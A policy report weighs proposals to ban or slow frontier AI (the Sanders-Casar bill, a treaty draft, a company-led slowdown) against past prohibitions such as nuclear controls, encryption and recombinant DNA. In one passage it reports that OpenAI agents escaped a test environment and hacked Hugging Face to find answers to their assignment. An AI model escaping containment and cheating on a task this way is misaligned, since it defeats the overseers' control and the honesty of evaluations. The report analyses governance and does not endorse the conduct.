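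*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models lag closed ones by finding the first closed model on public sale that matched an open-weight model's score on a combined set of tests. On 3 December the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

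Other measures give longer delays. Epoch AI finds that the delay has averaged four months since January 2026. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a delay of four to six months on published tests but eight to ten months on tests whose questions were secret, perhaps because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Laboratories also have unreleased models, so the true frontier is further ahead than any of these figures show.

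If the leading companies stopped and nobody else did, open-weight developers could catch up within a year, and perhaps much sooner. A limit would have to bind at least both the American and Chinese developers, so it would depend on two rival governments. Their rivalry makes an agreement harder than it was for the biologists of 1974, who could reach one at a conference.

### Why nobody can recall a released model

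A model's weights are its trained parameters, stored as an ordinary computer file. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At one byte each, they would fit on a single large hard drive. A government could order a website to take the file down, but it could not find every copy already made, just as American prosecutors could not retrieve the copies of PGP. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards.

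Running such a model takes more hardware than storing it. Holding Kimi's parameters in memory at that size would take at least 22 H200 chips. Most individuals could not run the full model, but a criminal group with money to rent chips could. The roughly 760 chips allowed under the November rule could run more than thirty copies.

Some open-weight models already have abilities that governments worry about. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test from October 2026 in which GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. A later ban on training would not affect that model.

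The US government has so far been reluctant to restrict open weights. The Diffusion Rule's control on weights applied only to closed models, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. The Bureau never enforced it and formally removed it in November 2026.

### Why a fixed threshold loses its grip

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. The table shows how long a developer with 760 H100s would need to reproduce an ability that initially takes 10²⁶ calculations, if the number of calculations needed halves every eight months. That rate is close to past estimates for language models, and 760 H100s provide about as much computing as the November rule lets a data centre supply to Chinese companies without a licence.

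| Years later | Calculations needed | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10 years |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 16 months |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 2 months |
| 6 | 2 × 10²³ | 1 week |

The threshold would still slow anyone trying to build the most capable model, because the frontier would also have moved. But if one ability is dangerous, such as designing a pandemic virus, a fixed threshold would delay its spread by only a few years. Officials could keep lowering the threshold, but each cut would restrict more universities and ordinary businesses. The 40-bit limit on exported encryption also went out of date as computers got faster.

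### What breaking the limit would be worth

The commercial gain from frontier AI would be far greater than from any of the technologies prohibited in the past. Strong encryption was probably the most valuable of those, but mostly because it helped companies sell browsers and other software.

By comparison, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $413 billion on capital investment in 2025, and Quartz (2026) reports projections of $600 billion to $700 billion for 2026. Much of this pays for data centres, and the companies expect to earn the money back. Epoch AI estimates that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4 per cent of US GDP in early 2026.

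A fine would have to be enormous to outweigh such sums. If a forbidden model would bring in an extra $10 billion, and the company had an even chance of getting caught and expected to gain nothing by waiting, the fine would have to exceed $20 billion to make the company better off obeying. Prison sentences for executives, or the loss of access to new chips, might deter it without so large a fine.

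These figures overstate the temptation in one respect. A limit on new frontier models would leave companies free to sell their existing ones, so a company would gain only the additional revenue from a better model by breaking it. If its rivals also stopped, it wouldn't have to spend billions to keep up with them, so it might welcome a pause that applied to everyone even if it would fight one that applied only to itself.

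Military interest would make a limit on frontier AI harder to enforce. The Bureau justifies its November rule partly by arguing that advanced AI could help a hostile government develop weapons of mass destruction, spy on computer networks and spread disinformation. A government that believes this has strong reasons both to limit its enemies' AI and to avoid limiting its own. Countries seldom give up a weapon that offers a decisive advantage, and many officials think AI will offer one.

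### Where to draw the line

A limit on computing is the clearest option, because a company knows roughly how many calculations a training run will take before it starts. But companies could try to stay under the limit by dividing the work. The November rule addresses this by adding together "linked data centers", which share work as if they were one facility. It also exempts systems that recommend products or social media posts. These systems can run on the same chips as frontier AI, so officials who count chips also have to find out what the chips are used for.

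A limit on a model's abilities would come closer to what people fear, but it would have the same weakness that troubled gain-of-function policy after 2014. Developers can't be sure what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. A developer could honestly predict that a model would fall below the limit and learn otherwise only after the dangerous model existed. Testers may also miss an ability that a user later discovers.

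A ban on AI that builds better AI would be the hardest to define. Engineers already use AI models to write code, find errors and plan experiments, so a rule that forbade all of this would stop a lot of ordinary programming. If the rule forbade only fully automatic research, a company could get around it by having one person approve each step. Inspectors would then have to judge how much that person contributed, which would be about as hard as proving "express purpose" under Florida's weather law.

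A law banning superintelligence would need its own definition of the term. Under a recent executive order, the Bureau's rule uses "Super Intelligence" to mean what most people call artificial intelligence, but many people who want a ban mean something far more capable than any present model.

### What outsiders can see

Anyone with money for satellite images can find a very large data centre. Epoch AI's researchers start with company announcements, news reports and building permits. They estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment, or from the number of chips if they know it. They expect about 80 per cent of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. The largest data centres are slow to build and hard to hide, like the battleships that naval powers limited between the world wars, though developers can finish a data centre of this size in under two years.

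Smaller sites are harder to find, especially those that use less than 100 megawatts. But a 100-megawatt site could hold roughly 77,000 H100s, at about 1.3 kilowatts each including their share of the server, and do 10²⁶ calculations in under six weeks. The 760 chips in the November threshold would need only about 1 megawatt. Satellites could therefore help enforce a limit on the very largest training runs, but not a much stricter one.

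Satellites also can't show what the chips are doing. Companies can use the same building to train a new model or to answer customers' questions with an old one, and several companies may be doing both there at once. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses computing power unless suppliers have to check who their customers are. To verify a limit on training, inspectors would also need to know what each chip had done, probably from records of its work or devices that measured it.

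Companies and armies would resist, because those records could reveal how they train their models or what they use them for. AI probably belongs in Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone", because it is widely used and its military and civilian uses look alike. But its data centres are more separate from ordinary life than drones or laptops, so inspectors could visit them without searching the whole economy.

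Coe and Vaynman's formula shows how much detection matters. Suppose a secret programme has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding in a given period, and the other side has a 50 per cent chance of noticing it before then. If we ignore the cost of the attempt, a deal can hold as long as the advantage from cheating is no more than three times what each side saves by avoiding a race. If the chance of noticing falls to 10 per cent, the advantage can be no more than 1.4 times those savings. These probabilities are invented, and nobody has good figures for AI.

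### Encryption or nuclear technology?

For RAND in 2024, Vermeer compared AI with four earlier technologies and asked which features had made each easier or harder to govern. The first four columns of answers below are Vermeer's, and the last is this report's judgement about frontier AI in late 2026.

| Feature | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
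| Serious safety or security risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, at the time of Asilomar | Yes |
| Expensive or difficult to develop | Yes | Less so over time | No | No | Yes at the frontier, less so for older abilities |
| Physical items that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes for training, much less after release |

Vermeer concluded that the right way to govern AI depends on how it develops. If AI poses serious risks and needs scarce equipment, governments could borrow from nuclear controls, including an international agency. If the risks are small, they could leave most decisions to private bodies, as they did with the internet. If AI is dangerous but cheap to build, Vermeer prefers shared professional norms like those that genetic engineers developed. He warns that strict controls could fail in that case, as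 they did with encryption.

The argument for comparing AI to encryption is based on the finished product, because model weights, like PGP, are information that people can copy almost for free. American courts might also protect their publication as speech, and controls could push customers towards foreign suppliers. Vermeer advises governments to be wary of any scheme that depends heavily on stopping the spread of software or model weights. Open-weight models have since stayed only a short time behind the frontier, which supports that advice.

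The nuclear comparison is stronger for training. In the 1960s President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade, but only ten have built them. Vermeer attributes much of this restraint to controls on physical things such as uranium and missiles. Secrecy was less effective. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts how the physicist Leo Szilard, starting in 1939, persuaded some journals to hold back papers on nuclear fission. Soviet physicists noticed that the papers had stopped appearing and became more convinced that a bomb was possible. Spies helped the Soviet Union build the bomb it tested in 1949.

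The nuclear comparison fits AI models before they are built, and the PGP comparison fits them after release. A government can try to prevent a model from being built by controlling scarce hardware, as the nuclear powers controlled uranium, but after release it has little more power to contain the model than officials had to contain PGP. The nuclear comparison also weakens with time, because the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight months, while the uranium needed for a bomb does not fall at anything like that rate. To keep a dangerous ability rare for decades, governments would have to extend their controls from a few giant data centres to ordinary computers, whose owners would have many more reasons to object.

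## How would current proposals to restrict frontier AI fare by the historical record?

Most current proposals would probably slow frontier AI for a while without stopping it, and most share a weakness with an earlier prohibition. Foreign companies could overtake American ones during a national pause. Lawmakers would struggle to define a ban on AI that improves itself. A slowdown among the leading companies would last only as long as they all wanted it. A treaty between the United States and China could avoid some of these problems, but President Trump opposes international limits on AI.

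### The 2023 letter and Italy's block

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. If they refused, it wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" (quoted in Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*).

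More than 30,000 people, including Elon Musk, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, but the company kept developing GPT-4. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* observes that AI development seemed to speed up after the letter, and that Musk started his own AI company.

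Few signers of the 2023 letter ran a laboratory that could have trained a stronger model than GPT-4. Unlike the biologists behind the 1974 pause, they did not control anything needed by the laboratories they hoped to stop.

Italy went further than the letter, though for a different reason. On 31 March 2023 its data protection authority announced an order against ChatGPT, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users, then restored the service four weeks later after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

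*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. It compared the change in output after Italy blocked ChatGPT with the change in other European countries, where ChatGPT was still available. Italian output fell by about 50 per cent in the first two working days and then recovered.

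Kreitmeir and Raschky also studied Google searches and the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. They compared Italy's data with a combination of other countries' data that had closely tracked it before the block. Interest in tools for getting round internet restrictions rose significantly in Italy relative to this combination. This suggests that output recovered because programmers evaded the block, but some may have gone back to working without ChatGPT.

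The 50 per cent figure calls for caution because it covers only two days. In a later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, the same economists studied more than 36,000 GitHub users. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code after the block, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. The evidence of evasion is more convincing, but it concerns the use of a finished product. The free software that lets a programmer reach a foreign website does not enable anyone to train a frontier model.

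### What the current proposals would forbid

| Proposal | What it would forbid | Who would have to obey | Detection and penalty | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Everyone, if governments made it law | None specified | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support |
| Draft treaty, November 2025 | Large training runs; research towards superintelligence | Member states and everyone in them | Chip tracking and inspections; penalties up to military action | Safe conditions for resuming development |
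| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Superintelligence and its "precursors" permanently; other advanced AI temporarily | Everyone under US law | Monitoring by a new department; up to 20 years in prison; closure of companies | For the pause, a working department with clear rules; for the ban, nothing |
| Casar's narrower ban, November 2026 | AI that builds better AI | Developers under US law | Not yet settled | "Better control on the situation" |
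| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Any model that a court agrees to block | Frontier developers | Outside evaluators; court orders | No general pause to end |
| Coordinated slowdown, September 2026 | Improving models faster than safety work can keep up | Companies that agree to it | Auditors; other penalties unsettled | Not yet settled |

### Banning superintelligence by statement or treaty

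The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can greatly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people have signed the statement, including the Nobel prizewinner Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

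Like the UN's 2005 declaration on cloning, the statement is not legally binding. If governments turned it into law, the condition for lifting the ban would probably cause the most trouble, because nobody has the job of deciding when scientists agree or how much public support is enough. Experts already disagree about how dangerous AI is and could go on disagreeing for decades. Some signatories would be happy with a permanent ban, but a company that expected never to resume the work would have one less reason to obey.

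A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, published a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor many smaller ones. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in a registered facility. If any country, member or not, seemed to be building superintelligence, members could respond with anything from trade restrictions to military action.

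The closest precedents are the limits on battleships and nuclear material, because inspectors would mostly be counting large or scarce objects. The 16-chip limit makes sense for this purpose because sixteen H100s would take about five years to do 10²⁴ calculations, so a small hidden cluster would be a slow way to cheat. The November export rule lets a data centre supply about 760 chips to Chinese companies, and those chips would do the same number of calculations in five to six weeks.

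Members would also outlaw research that brought superintelligence closer or made the treaty harder to verify. Without this ban, better training methods would soon make the limit ineffective. If the number of calculations needed for a given ability halves every eight months, an ability that takes 10²⁵ calculations today will take 10²⁴ in a little over two years.

But new training methods are ideas, which inspectors can't count as they count chips. The NSA had the same difficulty with academic cryptographers. Scher and colleagues warn that new methods could make the treaty less effective, and this is the most likely way for it to fail if governments adopt it. They acknowledge that the political will to do so doesn't yet exist.

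### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill would also ban any system with even one of six "precursor" traits. These include the capacity to deceive humans and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

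The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). That is a low threshold for 2026. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about twice as many operations to train GPT-4.

The bill might outlaw existing products as soon as it passed. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, points out that one forbidden trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors' press release had said that today's models can automate such research. None of the five older prohibitions took away something so many people already used at work, and the encryption controls lost support when far fewer people depended on encryption than now depend on AI.

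The pause would end when the new department was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. A president could prolong it by leaving posts empty, much as officials blocked IVF funding by never reviving an ethics board, or shorten it by rushing out weak rules.

AI development abroad is a bigger threat to the pause. If officials needed three years to write the rules, as they did after the 2014 pause on gain-of-function funding, Chinese developers would have plenty of time to catch up. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but the pause would start immediately. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

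Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies could no longer train their models on the output of ever better American ones and would find fewer new methods to steal. This is a good argument while Chinese developers are behind. It is less convincing once they catch up with American models that have stopped improving, because their own researchers could keep making progress.

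Within the United States, the law would be much easier to enforce than the rules on free encryption software, because it would mainly affect a few large companies. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum under Britain's 2001 cloning law, and a company would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". However, Reason notes that the criminal penalties also cover reckless violations. A company that tested its model for a forbidden trait might produce the evidence for its own prosecution, which would give it a reason to test less.

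### Banning AI that builds better AI

Casar has also suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems. He thinks a bill this narrow might win some Republican votes. He called for a ban in November, a day after METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period that ended in October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

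Other Democrats have similar ideas. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist. Representative Lori Trahan's updated FRONTIER Act treats self-improvement as a new category of catastrophic risk, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

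These proposals most resemble the restrictions on gain-of-function research. In both fields, the research people fear grows out of ordinary research, and officials have to decide how far it can go before it becomes dangerous. When asked how a ban on self-improvement would work, Casar pointed to the broader Act, which uses the term "self-improvement" only once and never defines it. The Act's standard of "greatly accelerate" will also become outdated. If AI doubles the speed of research, every developer will soon treat that speed as normal, and officials will have to either outlaw common tools or raise the limit. The proposals are therefore most likely to fail because AI advances past the limits they set.

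### The bill that Anthropic circulated

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Model evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates thought the bill was weaker than the main one already before Congress. They also disliked a clause that would override some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that clause.

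In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, again set out principles for legislation and described steps the company was taking voluntarily. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

The nearest precedent is the court order against *The Progressive*'s article on hydrogen bombs, which became pointless once a newspaper had printed similar information. A court could act on a model that its developer still controlled, but by the time officials could prove an imminent catastrophe, another company might have released a comparable model for anyone to download. The procedure would leave companies free to develop almost anything, so they would have little reason to evade it, and it would probably last.

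### A slowdown agreed by the companies

AI lab leaders began calling for a slowdown after a security failure in July 2026. During a safety exercise, more than a thousand OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped their test environment. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its training.

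Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Fortune (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not promise to slow down themselves. They cited "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". This is the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline, in which every company might prefer that all of them slowed down, but each does better by continuing, whatever its rivals do.

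On 12 September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". According to Gibson's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026), Amodei also wanted auditors to check the companies' safety standards. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day.

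Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies. They argue that the leaders' public exchange amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, which would make subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They accept that any company may slow down by itself and that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption, but they object to what they call "collective restraint".

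Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law. An article in Lawfare argued that even uncertainty about the law discourages laboratories from cooperating on safety, and that policymakers could protect such cooperation more clearly. Most antitrust experts who answered a question on the issue for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

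The obvious precedent for a voluntary pause by AI companies is the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research, in which scientists also had to trust their rivals to wait. But the biologists were not selling anything, so they had no customers to complain. The biotechnology trade body that declared a moratorium on human cloning in 1997 represented companies, but none of them sold cloning. AI companies would be agreeing to hold back their main product. Antitrust law may also force them to decide separately, and a company that slowed down alone would risk losing business to its competitors.

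The most likely cause of failure is therefore that insiders withdraw their support. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes past commitments from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and says none has taken meaningful steps to honour them. That is a little harsh on OpenAI, which stopped training after the July breach and delayed its Astra model in September to strengthen safeguards. But OpenAI paused briefly and alone, as Paul Berg did in 1971, and its competitors carried on.

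The companies would also need a way to check on one another. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reports Jakub Pachocki's suggestion that they use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones, and better models score lower. Companies could not get around a limit on perplexity by using chips more efficiently, as they could with a limit on computing. But developers add many abilities after a model has learned to predict text, and those might not affect the score.

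Some critics don't want AI companies to manage a slowdown at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Hurlbut and other critics of Asilomar made the same complaint about scientists who wrote their own rules. The complaint is stronger for AI because a slowdown could protect the leading company's position.

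### The case that history favours restraint

Maas gives the fullest version of this argument in his essay for Verfassungsblog. He thinks people remember the weapons that were built and the treaties that failed, but forget the projects that governments dropped. In his view, the record of restraint is imperfect but better than national self-interest would predict or than many people expected at the time. Governments also gave up projects because of bureaucratic quarrels, diplomatic bargains and public pressure, so campaigners have several ways to bring about restraint.

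He himself replies that AI lacks most of the features that helped. It already makes money, no single institution controls it and in 2022 the public did not strongly dislike it. Public opinion may be changing. Axios reports that Sanders and Bannon, who agree on little else, both oppose new data centres. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that some current employees of AI companies have endorsed the Sanders bill. Even if opinion does change, the companies would still have the same financial reasons to continue.

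Other historians argue for acting early. Issues in Science and Technology gives the example of the polygraph, or lie detector, which a Californian police officer developed in 1921. American courts soon refused to accept its results as evidence because scientists did not generally trust them, but by then the police and the newspapers liked it, and employers also began using it. In 1983 a congressional agency estimated that people outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year, mostly to job applicants and employees.

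Cambridge, Massachusetts, acted sooner on recombinant DNA. The city added its own biohazards committee and laboratory inspections to the NIH rules, and still became a centre of the biotechnology industry. This is good evidence that early rules need not destroy an industry, but weaker evidence that an industry would survive a long ban, since Cambridge's moratorium lasted only a few months.

### The case that history does not favour it

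Barnett and colleagues argue that bans fail when a technology offers quick and overwhelming gains, and President Trump describes AI in those terms. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he told the UN General Assembly in September. If he is right, the history of nuclear weapons is a better guide than the history of cloning, and no leading power stopped developing nuclear weapons before it had the bomb.

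Supporters of a ban dispute how much a country would gain by building superintelligence first. Sanders argues that it is irresponsible to let companies build stronger systems when their leaders acknowledge that they are losing control. A government that expected to lose control of superintelligence would gain nothing from being first. Much of the disagreement about precedents is about whether the winner would keep control. People who think it would see an arms race, while others see an experiment that endangers whoever runs it, as gene splicing seemed to in 1974. Past bans can't show which view is right about AI.

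A second objection is that Asilomar is a poor model, because the biologists mostly worked together at universities while AI developers work for competing companies. An article in Harvard International Review gives the example of OpenAI, which declined to explain how it trained GPT-4, partly because of competition. The article therefore recommends "speed bumps" and strong public oversight over a complete pause.

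AI firms differ from the biologists who worked under the NIH guidelines, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. Biologists raced one another for the insulin gene, and private firms followed the guidelines largely for fear of stricter laws. Competing firms can therefore obey a common rule if they expect a stricter one otherwise. But AI firms have no common funder like NIH, which could punish a laboratory without going to court. The government might gain similar power by controlling the supply of chips.

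A third objection is that an ineffective ban deprives the government of oversight, as the American restriction on IVF funding did. An AI company that moved its research abroad, or hid it, would stop inviting groups like METR to measure what its models can do.

This argument is strong against a ban without monitoring, but weaker against the Sanders bill, which would create a department to monitor frontier models. It also assumes that the government already has oversight that a ban would reduce. Much of what outsiders now know about frontier models comes from companies that disclose it voluntarily and could stop even without a ban.

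### How much the old cases can tell us

None of the older prohibitions needed perfect compliance. If one laboratory had broken the 1974 pause, the most likely result would have been an unwanted experiment, and the NSA still benefited from weak encryption when some people had PGP. Many supporters of a superintelligence ban believe that a single violation could kill everyone. On that view, a ban might fail even if nearly everyone obeyed it for fifty years, and none of the past cases comes close to showing that governments could achieve stricter compliance than that.

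The past is more instructive for people who only want more time, because several prohibitions delayed what they targeted by months or years. A delay is useful if somebody does the safety work while it lasts. The biologists who paused their research in 1974 did enough of that work to resume with safeguards, while the flu researchers who paused in 2012 left much of it unfinished. Amodei writes that "we must make wise use of the time we gain". AI researchers would face a difficulty the biologists did not, since some of the experiments needed to make powerful models safe may require training such models.
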